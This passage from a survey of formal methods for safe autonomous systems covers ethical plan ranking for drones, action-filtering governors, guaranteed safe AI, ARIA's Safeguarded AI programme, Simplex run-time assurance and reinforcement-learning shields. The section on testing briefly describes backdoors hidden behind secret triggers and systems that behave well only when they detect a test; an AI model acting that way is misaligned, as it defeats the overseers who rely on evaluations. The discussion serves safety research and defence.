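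Lyon and van Berkel closed these gaps with a procedure that always ends and returns either a proof or a counter-model (a situation in which the formula is false). An agent can use it to check what its duties are, whether a choice complies with them, and whether it can still fulfil all of them together. Lyon and van Berkel concede that such methods may not suit decisions that must be made quickly. Even without duties, reasoning about the choices of several agents belongs to a class of problems for which the time needed can grow very rapidly with the length of the formula.

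### Choosing the least bad plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent to fly an unmanned aircraft in emergencies, when every option may break some rule. They extended the BDI language Gwendolen to create Ethan. The agent's ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, and the researchers treat these plans as ethical by default. If no plan applies, or the plans it has tried have not worked, the agent requests new ones from an external planner, which lists the ethical concerns that each new plan might violate.

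The designers give every concern a rank, and a higher number means that violating it is worse. The ranking depends on the phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. To compare two plans, the agent counts the violations of each at the highest rank and prefers the plan with fewer. If the counts are equal, it moves to the next rank down. Two plans with equal counts at every rank are equally ethical.

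Suppose that the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The relevant concerns are hitting people (5), damaging critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), breaking the rule against flying below 500 feet (2) and damaging the aircraft itself (1). The planner offers three plans:

| Plan | Ranks of the concerns it violates |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with overhead power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
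| Land in a field with people in it | 5, 2 |
| Land on an empty public road | 4, 2 |

The field with people comes last because it is the only plan with a violation at rank 5. The other two plans tie at rank 4, but the power lines count against the first field at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

Under this rule, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a more serious one. The rule is easy to read and check, but it ignores how likely a violation is, which a careful human pilot would consider. It also ignores how severe the violation would be, so a slight risk of hitting one person counts the same as near-certainty of hitting several.

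For the verification, the researchers returned to two aircraft meeting head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers a left turn, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2), a return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4), and an emergency landing, which carries that same risk and also violates concerns of ranks 3 and 2. The agent turns left, and if the intruder matches that turn too, it heads for base. The model checker AJPF let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, so that plans succeeded and failed in every possible order. It verified four properties of the form

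□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L)),

where L contains φ and the concerns listed after it, in order of rank. Whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan violates φ, it also believes that every other untried plan violates something in L. Each check explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

Dennis and colleagues conclude that the agent does something unethical only if its other options are even less ethical. The four properties are slightly weaker, because they allow the alternatives to be equally bad at the top rank. Suppose a faulty agent chose the emergency landing over the return to base after the left turn failed. Both plans risk hitting an aircraft, so the agent would satisfy all four properties even though it had ignored the tie-break. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.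 In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) qualify the result, saying that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

"Available" is an equally important qualification, because the researchers hard-coded the planners for their scenarios instead of building a general one. If a planner overlooks a better route or attaches the wrong concerns to a plan, the aircraft does the wrong thing even though the theorem holds. The researchers also assumed that the designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, their rankings may not determine which of two concerns is worse.

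The theorem doesn't protect against a mistake in the ranking either, and the 2013 paper contains one. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway while a manned aircraft crosses ahead. The text ranks a collision with that aircraft as the worst violation, so the agent turns left into the runway lights. But the printed program lists the ranks in reverse, presumably by accident. Under the selection rule, an agent with those ranks would go straight on towards the manned aircraft, and one could still prove that it follows its policy.

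### Two filters on proposed actions

In this design, the external planner proposes plans and the agent judges them. Two other designs of the period put the ethical judgement in a separate component that filters actions before the robot carries them out. Both resemble the later filters for learned systems, although the rest of the robot was usually conventional software.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an ethical governor for military unmanned aircraft. It checks each plan before execution and blocks any that would violate its ethical constraints. The governor treats these constraints as absolute, whereas Ethan allows a violation when the alternatives are worse. Such a filter is useful only if the constraints are right, the information about the situation is accurate, and doing nothing is acceptable when every plan is blocked.

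Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argued in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that a component that can only veto actions can't make a robot step in to prevent an accident. Their robot simulates the outcomes of the tasks its controller proposes and can add tasks of its own. Its design develops the idea of a governor with a "consequence engine", which Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) had also studied in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*.

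They tested the design with two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 m by 2.5 m, one of them standing in for a human. The arena contained a dangerous object and a safe one. The ethical layer runs about once a second:

1. The controller proposes tasks, such as walking to either object.
2. A simulator predicts the paths of both robots and scores each task by how close the "human" comes to danger, how close the robot comes to danger, and how near the robot gets to its objective.
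3. If every task would bring the "human" too close to danger, a planner adds three points at which the robot could intercept it, and the simulator scores those as well.
4. A decision module selects the best task and passes it on for execution.

The decision module follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Bremner and colleagues chose as a familiar test case, not a serious code. Human safety comes first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. If several tasks are safe enough for the human, the module treats them as equally safe and uses the next law to choose between them. In one experiment, the "human" stood still and the robot's own objective was the dangerous object. Nobody had ordered the robot to go there, so it went to the safe object.

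The team verified the decision module alone. An earlier version had combined the scores into a single number, but people found the result hard to interpret, and arbitrary numbers gave a model checker too many states to search. The new module uses only comparisons, such as whether task 1 leaves the human safer than task 2. The team used AJPF to explore every combination of these comparisons and the module's other inputs, and verified properties that express Asimov's laws. Because the module was written in Python, they had to translate it for AJPF, and they recommended developing a model checker for Python. They describe their robot as the first of its kind whose ethical reasoning had been formally verified, which implies that nobody had done this for Arkin's governor.

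The proof did not cover the simulator, which serves as the robot's world model. The team proved only that the robot chooses correctly given the simulator's predictions. The simulator assumes that a human walks in a straight line towards an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops within half a metre of the robot. Interception depends on the last assumption. A person who steps around the robot would defeat the plan, although the layer would detect the new path within about a second.

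### The objection from small domains

The main objection to this branch of work is that it worked only in small, hand-built domains. The hospital case has two actions, the aircraft case has three plans at a time, and the arena has two objects. Bremner and colleagues describe earlier implementations as mostly initial proofs of principle, and admit that their own method of generating interception points does not generalise well. Dennis and colleagues left open how their approach would scale.

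One reply is that the verified part can stay small while the domain grows. The arena robot's decision module receives only comparisons, so the same proof would cover a larger arena, or a street, as long as another component supplied the comparisons. This is a good argument for the decision module, but it leaves the harder work to the simulator and the planner. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) addressed part of that work by extending ethical judgement from single actions to whole plans generated by a planning system, and studied how hard such judgements are to compute.

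Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged that their method fails wherever people cannot formulate an ethical code for the robot, and concluded that nobody should deploy a robot in life-or-death situations of that kind. This is reasonable advice about deployment, but it assumes that overseers who can write down a code will write down the right one. Dennis and Fisher (2024) doubt this in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They argue that collecting the values of the people affected is not enough to guarantee that a system built on those values is correct, and some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution.

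## The case for checking outputs: guaranteed safe AI

Bremner and colleagues verified their robot's choices but not the simulator that predicted the outcomes. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI instead want people to scrutinise the model that predicts what an action will do, and they accept that nobody may understand the system that proposes the action.

### What the guarantee consists of

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by conditions on its specification, checker and world model. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The checker must provide a quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if possible, allow more outcomes than could really occur rather than fewer.

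The strongest form of guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A weaker form is an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, an estimate of such a bound also counts under the definition, as long as it converges as the checker does more computing.

In the formal version, a world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy π and world model *m* a value ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1. The checker computes or estimates this value, and the system qualifies if it falls within a range people have declared permissible.

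The model returns a set of distributions instead of one because there are two kinds of uncertainty. In the head-on encounter between two aircraft, engineers may have enough weather records to describe the wind with probabilities, but no basis for estimating how likely the other pilot is to turn left. The second kind is called Knightian uncertainty, and the model can handle it by listing the pilot's options without assigning them probabilities. Suppose our aircraft proposes a right turn, and the probability of passing too close is 0.0001 if the other pilot also turns right, 0.001 if they fly straight and 0.03 if they turn left. The checker has to use the worst figure, 0.03, so it rejects the turn if the limit is 0.01.

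The model itself may also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for this. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe for *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, so guarantees over longer periods need much more accurate models. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which can't be proved within the model.

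### How the components are graded

Research proposals differ widely in what they would use for each component. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on three scales by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. A high rank doesn't mean anyone knows how to make that option work.

| Component | Bottom grade | A middle grade | Top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system | 3: models of cause and effect, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited | 5: none; the specification must hold in every possible world |
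| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks decide when some human concepts apply | 7: a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Checker (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: an automated search for inputs that cause failures, guided by the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

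The world-model scale runs from grade 0 to grade 5. At grade 0 there is no world model, and the developers rely on assumptions that nobody has written down. Grade 1 is a trained simulator that is itself a black box, and grade 4 is a model formally verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Grade 5 needs no world model because the property holds whatever the environment does. One system can mix grades, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

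On the specification scale, grade 1 is a pool of human judges who follow their intuitions, and grade 2 is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. Grade 3 covers handwritten specifications of limited properties, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft. Grade 6 specifications are also handwritten but cover safety comprehensively.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the checker must be at grade 8 or above to give strong guarantees. Methods at grades 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. A grade 8 method also shows how much it has left uncovered when it stops. This requirement is stricter than the definition, which allows an estimate that merely converges. It is also more useful, because an estimate that will eventually be right may still be badly wrong when someone has to decide whether to deploy the system.

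The worked examples for guaranteed safe AI vary greatly in difficulty. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is that the two programs are equivalent and that the new one lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Engineers could write all of this down. For a medical diagnosis system, the suggested specification is to diagnose diseases precisely, explain their causes and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body. This specification only restates the task, and it would need much more work before a checker could use it.

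### Why the system can stay a black box

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if the checker and the world model together establish that the AI's output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if the AI remains uninterpretable, and regardless of how it was trained or built. This separates their position from the older work on agents.

The checker proves a statement of the form "if this output takes effect in any situation the model allows, the probability of harm is at most *p*". The proof depends on the output, the model and the definition of harm, but not on the reasons for the output. Suppose a neural network proposes a right turn because it has misclassified a reflection on its camera lens as a mountain. If the turn keeps the two aircraft far enough apart under every behaviour in the model, it is as safe as the same turn from a network that detected the other aircraft. Even if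 a network chose its manoeuvres to cause a collision, the checker would approve only those that met the specification.

Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the network without redoing the specification and the world model. But the guarantee then depends entirely on these two components. If the world model leaves out a way an output can cause harm, a harmful output may pass the check, even though knowing the system's reasons might have warned engineers. The guarantee also covers only what goes through the checker, so a system that can affect the world by some other route needs containment as well.

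To check a single proposed manoeuvre, the checker needs only the manoeuvre, not the network that produced it. To guarantee a whole policy, it must prove that every manoeuvre the network might propose is safe, and this generally requires computing with the network's weights. The checker treats the weights as part of a mathematical function and doesn't need to find any beliefs in them, but some networks are much easier to analyse this way than others.

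### What testing cannot exclude

The main argument for this effort is that testing can't provide enough confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even this overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million without a failure. Being 95% confident that the rate is below one per million would take about three million miles without a failure. The result also applies only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

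Someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, and make it cryptographically hard for anyone without the trigger to find. A system might also detect features that occur only in tests and behave well when they are present, in which case more testing of the same kind would not expose the problem.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, contrasts evaluations with guarantees. An evaluation samples a model's answers to a finite set of questions and estimates how often they are unsafe. But users can ask other questions, or build the model into software that calls it repeatedly, which creates conditions nobody tested. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that, for every set of starting conditions *C* in an infinite family *I*, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at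 most *p*%.

The argument shows that testing is not enough for high confidence, without showing that proof is enough. The family *I* is part of the world model, so a situation the testers failed to imagine may be missing from *I* too. The advantages of the proof are that it covers everything in *I*, including combinations nobody would have thought to try, and that *I* is written down for others to criticise. Operators can also watch for signs that the actual situation falls outside *I*. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio that includes evaluations, since these are cheaper and available now.

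They also compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, could search for weaknesses in the theory its engineers used.

### Outcomes, costs and distrust

A second argument is that a world model allows guarantees about outcomes, which are what people usually care about. Dalrymple's thesis offers a specification of harm, which in simplified notation is

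P(∃v: Harmed(v) with the AI ∧ ¬Harmed(v) had the AI done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

The AI must have less than a one in ten thousand chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To evaluate this, the checker has to run the world model twice with the same chance events, once with the AI's actions and once without them.

The comparison protects the AI from blame for accidents that would have happened anyway. However, an AI that always does nothing also satisfies the specification, even if it could easily have prevented an injury. Bremner and colleagues had raised the same complaint about components that can only veto actions. The thesis calls for separate specifications for task success, which would rule out the idle AI in some cases.

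Dalrymple and colleagues describe another definition of harm, based on work by Halpern and others. An action harms someone if it leaves them below a default level of well-being, which depends on the context, and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Under this definition, a doctor who withholds an ordinary treatment can do harm if the default includes the treatment. Someone has to choose the default, and Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

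The third argument is that checking each new AI system should take less work than checking the last, because specifications and verification tools can be reused. Evaluations have to be repeated for every new system, which tempts developers to make them less thorough. The argument is most convincing when successive systems do the same job. A model of the power grid can be used to check many generations of grid controllers, but it won't help verify the design of a clinical trial.

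Finally, parties who distrust each other can check the same proof certificate, which lets a simple program confirm a property of an output. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that several nuclear treaties succeeded largely because each side could verify that the other was not diverting its nuclear activities to military use. If two countries agreed on a specification and a world model, each could run its own checker on the other's certificates. The 2024 thesis adds that zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why, might let them do this without exposing secrets, although these proofs need a lot of computing.

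A certificate can show that a particular controller meets the specification, but not that the other party is running that controller. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, lists among the open problems how to give whoever receives a proof good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

### Proofs down to the hardware

Proposals within guaranteed safe AI differ in what people must trust. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to trust as little as possible. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro start from the fact that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that were taken for granted in the proofs.

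They therefore propose building systems from simple "provably compliant" parts, such as sensors, memory devices and processors. Each part would come with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification, and would follow a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. A compliant sensor, for example, would detect interference and erase its secret cryptographic keys, so that nobody could use it to send false readings under its name. The proof for a larger system would draw on the proofs for its parts.

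Some applications would not need a model of society or of human values. Examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place, for a limited time, or until someone switches them off remotely. Dalrymple and colleagues think such partial successes may be feasible even if the most ambitious plans are not.

The proposal is more concerned with how a system works internally than the general framework is. Tegmark and Omohundro would like to replace neural networks in all or key parts of deployed systems with conventional software that people can verify. An AI could write this software, or other tools could extract it from what a network has learned. People would not have to understand the AI that produced the program, or even the program's proof, because they could rely on a short proof checker.

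The most ambitious version derives the world model from physics, which would place it at grade 4. This would require immense computation, which its proponents hope to reduce by combining approximate models, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms. Even a perfect theory of physics would leave gaps, because whether a molecule is poisonous to people depends on what human cells are like, which we have to learn from observation.

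### A system that estimates harm

Yoshua Bengio's proposal starts from observation, and asks people to trust a learned system of a special kind. Its job is to work out which theories could explain the data and how probable each of them is. It would then estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, T) × P(T | data),

where the sum runs over the theories T. Most machine-learning methods can be confidently wrong in new situations. Keeping many theories in play guards against this, because theories that agree about familiar cases may disagree about an unfamiliar one.

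Exact calculation is usually impossible because there are too many theories. Bengio proposes training a neural network to sample theories in proportion to their probability. Larger networks and longer training should bring the samples closer to the correct distribution, and training can continue while the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues rate the resulting world model at grade 2, or at grade 4 if it passes further checks. To encourage theories that people can inspect, they suggest requiring that each theory survive translation into ordinary language and back.

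*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls such a system a Scientist AI. It is meant to explain the world rather than pursue goals in it. One component generates theories, and another uses them to answer questions. The system could serve as a guardrail for a separate AI agent, blocking any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

Averaging over theories can hide a danger. Suppose one theory has a 95% probability of being true and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while the only other theory gives it a 40% chance. The average is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would let the action through. If the second theory is true, this is a serious mistake. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and other colleagues derive bounds on the chance of harm under the true but unknown theory, by searching for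 a cautious theory that is still plausible given the data. In the example, such a search could return 40% and block the action. They leave open how to turn these results into a practical guardrail.

Bengio's approach has a larger trusted base than Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme because its final judgement comes from a trained network rather than a short program that people can inspect. The network is intended to have no goals, but someone still has to show that training produced the intended network and that its estimates have converged well enough in the cases that matter.

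### ARIA's gatekeeper

The main funded attempt to build a guaranteed safe system is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The Next Web (2024) reported its launch in April 2024, with Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the budget at £59 million over four years and described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits.

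In Dalrymple's design, the gatekeeper has three parts, each adapted from an existing frontier model:

1. The first helps experts write world models and specifications, and people audit every change.
2. The second searches for proof certificates, which a formally verified program checks.
3. The third is a training process that produces a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify.

The systems that help write the world model would be roughly at human level, while those that write the proofs might be far more capable. This makes sense because only human auditors can catch a misleading world model, whereas the proof checker will catch a false proof no matter how capable the system that wrote it.

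Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where a verified system would outperform existing methods. His larger political aim was to get rival developers to agree to this route. Under a simple game-theoretic model, they could find it in their interest to agree if researchers could show that the route would make superhuman AI safe within 15 years and would yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

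The first applications teams started work in 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports nine of these teams across the UK. One, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. It had planned to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation under that strand, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose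 none of the applicants. The money went to the programme's tools for writing models and checking proofs.

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than giving people general access through a chat interface. But a gatekeeper reduces the danger only from systems that people run behind it, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

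By May 2026 Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple, who became an adviser. In her thesis for the programme, Ammann considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before and shifts the focus to making society more resilient. AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it, so the programme aims to build open-source tools for large numbers of agents to produce code, hardware designs and control systems that come with proofs. Verified controllers for physical systems remain a later goal.

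The first target is cybersecurity. Ammann's main precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme that used formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have required much more work as systems grew, and she hopes AI can do that work. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It also accepts further proposals on a rolling basis, and a separate team will attack each system that the new projects verify. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027.

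These changes are weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper could work, because ARIA's stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress, the availability of dangerous models and the prospects for agreement. But they remove the planned large-scale test of the boldest claim of 2024, which was that a learned controller for a complex physical system could have a proven safety bound and still outperform its rivals. Software is an easier place to start, because many of its important properties can be verified with only a modest model of the outside world.

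Ammann also qualifies the idea that the AI's inner workings don't matter. Ammann assumes that AI agents can speed up verification without anyone trusting them blindly, but says that how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people increasingly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, and under the new plan AI agents will help write those too.

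## How proposed actions and plans are checked before they run

A system that checks the proposer's outputs during operation repeats a loop, perhaps many times a second for an aircraft or once per request for a software agent:

1. Sensors report the current state.
2. The proposer suggests an action or a plan.
3. The checker uses the world model to predict what could follow.
4. If every predicted outcome is acceptable, and the system could still reach safety afterwards, the action runs. Otherwise a backup controller takes over. This is a simple controller that engineers have verified separately.

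Control engineers call this run time assurance, and they used it before anyone proposed it for advanced AI. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The proposer in this case was a human pilot, and the check required only the aircraft's path and whether it could still pull up, not the reason the pilot had stopped flying.

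### A simple program that guards a complex one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, but can't verify a complicated program that is much faster. They run the fast program first, with a time limit. If it finishes in time, a checker goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if time runs out, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The fast program can rearrange items only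 through a verified component that prevents it from adding, changing or deleting any. Without this restriction, it could return an empty list, which would pass the check for order.

The result is correct whatever the fast program does. The system's worst-case running time is roughly the time limit plus the time Bubble Sort needs.

Physical systems are harder, because nobody can undo a command once it has moved an aircraft. There may also be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check something easier, which is whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller can still stabilise. If it might not, the checker rejects the command. Otherwise, the checker lets it run without establishing that it is correct.

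Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

### The recoverability condition

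A state can be acceptable now and still make an accident unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it violates no rule, but no driver or controller could stop it in time. A checker that tested only whether the next state was acceptable would approve each step towards the wall until the car could no longer stop in time.

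The checker therefore needs a smaller set of states. Let *A* be the set of acceptable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states *R* as a subset of *A* with the property that if the backup controller takes over anywhere in *R*, the system stays in *R* from then on. The condition for accepting an action is then:

In state *x*, accept action *a* only if every state that the world model allows after *a* is in *R*.

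Suppose the system starts in *R*. If the checker accepts an action, the next state is in *R* because of the condition. If the checker rejects it, the backup controller acts, and the next state is in *R* because of how *R* is defined. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system never leaves *R* and never reaches an unacceptable state.

This argument doesn't refer to the proposer, so here too the proposer can remain a black box. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that although the method should add to people's confidence in a system, they still need some confidence in the proposer itself.

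The proposer's freedom depends on the backup controller. A car with better brakes can recover from more states, so its checker can accept more actions. For simple systems, engineers can calculate *R* in advance. Where that is too difficult, the checker can simulate the backup manoeuvre, such as braking as hard as possible, from the predicted state to see whether it works.

A system can even use a backup controller that nobody has verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. For example, the system could always keep an escape plan that has already passed the check. It would accept a new action only together with a new escape plan that starts where the action ends. If the new plan failed the check, the system would follow the old one. In one of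 the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft, which provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

The argument assumes that the checker and the backup controller run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the checker or the backup, the guarantee no longer holds. Sha therefore wanted engineers to verify that the untrusted software can't corrupt the trusted parts, and that the trusted parts always run on time.

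### Shields computed from a specification

In Simplex, engineers design the backup controller and work out which states it can recover from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how a computer can derive the whole mechanism, called a shield, from a specification in temporal logic. The shield is meant to protect systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Such a program may try dangerous actions while it learns, so the shield has to work both during and after training.

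Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in. The learner decides when to open and close the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Part of the last requirement is

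G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

where G means "always", as in the traffic-light example, and X means "one second later". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

The computer treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. The environment picks how much water flows, within the stated limits, and the controller picks a valve position. The controller loses if it ever breaks the specification. To find the states from which the controller can always avoid losing, the standard method starts with all the acceptable states and deletes those from which the environment could force the controller out of the set. The smaller set may let the environment force the controller out from other states, so the computer repeats the step until nothing changes. The remaining states serve as *R*. The shield permits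 an action only if the action is certain to lead to one of these states.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the resulting shield enforces two thresholds that nobody had to write down. It doesn't let the learner open the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. We can confirm this by hand. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds and could admit 6 litres while nothing flows out, so 93 litres could become 99. When the water gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until there are at least 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 of them.

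Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could lead to a violation under some behaviour that the model allows. The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or let the learner choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" tests shields, which overrule a learner's unsafe actions, in small simulated worlds. In one, a neural network learned to drive a car around a block without hitting the walls. The unshielded version was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded version never crashed and learned faster. Computing the shield took two seconds. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield made the player surface before its oxygen ran out, without affecting how well it learned to score. But in a grid world with a moving opponent, some shielded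 learners settled on a longer route than necessary. Only a learner that submitted a ranked list of three actions, and received no penalty when the shield overruled it, found the best route.

These early results show that a shield doesn't have to make learning worse, but the conditions were favourable. The grid-world shields used exact models, and the Seaquest shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen. A learner may also become dependent on its shield. If the shield silently corrects unsafe choices and the learner still collects the reward, it never learns to avoid them, so operators can't safely remove the shield after training.

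If the tank ever behaves in a way that the model excludes, for instance because it leaks, the method counts the game as won by the controller, and the shield permits every action from then on. This is mathematically reasonable because the proof applies only when the model holds, but a real system would need a separate response to such a failure.

### Checking a whole plan

The two aircraft from the first section are 5 km apart and heading straight for each other at 75 m/s each. Suppose a learned policy controls one of them and proposes to hold course for 10 seconds, then turn 30° right. The specification requires the aircraft to stay at least 500 m apart.

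To keep the calculation short, assume that both aircraft turn instantly and never change speed. The other aircraft flies straight until ours turns. At that moment it may turn too, and the dangerous case is a turn towards the same side as ours, which for its pilot is a turn to the left. If *g* is the gap at that moment, α is our turn and β is the other aircraft's turn, the closest approach is

*d* = *g* × sin((α − β)/2).

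The formula follows from the other aircraft's motion as seen from our cockpit. The aircraft appears to move in a straight line at an angle of (α − β)/2 to the line joining the two aircraft, and it misses us by a distance *d*.

The gap shrinks by 150 m every second, so after 10 seconds it is 3,500 m. If the other aircraft flies straight, the closest approach is 3,500 × sin 15°, or 906 m. If it turns 10° towards the same side, the closest approach falls to 3,500 × sin 10°, or 608 m. The table gives the same calculation for other delays.

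| Delay before our 30° turn | Gap at the turn | Closest approach, other aircraft flies straight | Closest approach, other aircraft turns 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5,000 m | 1,294 m | 868 m |
| 10 s | 3,500 m | 906 m | 608 m |
| 15 s | 2,750 m | 712 m | 478 m |
| 20 s | 2,000 m | 518 m | 347 m |

The plan with a 10-second delay passes in both cases. If the policy had proposed a 15-second delay, the result would depend on the checker's world model. The plan would pass if the model included only straight flight by the other aircraft and fail if it also allowed a 10° turn, even though the checker's calculation would be correct in both cases.

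Making the model as cautious as possible would not help. If it allowed the other aircraft to turn 30°, the formula would give a closest approach of zero, and the checker would reject every plan with a 30° turn, even one that turned immediately. Our assumption of instant turns, however, makes the model too lenient. An aircraft turning at 3° per second takes ten seconds to complete a 30° turn, and the gap keeps shrinking during that time.

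A checker could look for the smallest change that makes the 15-second plan acceptable, rather than rejecting it outright. Turning 31° instead of 30° would increase the closest approach from 478 m to 501 m. Hobbs and colleagues describe a family of filters that adjust a command only as much as safety requires, whereas Simplex switches to a different controller.

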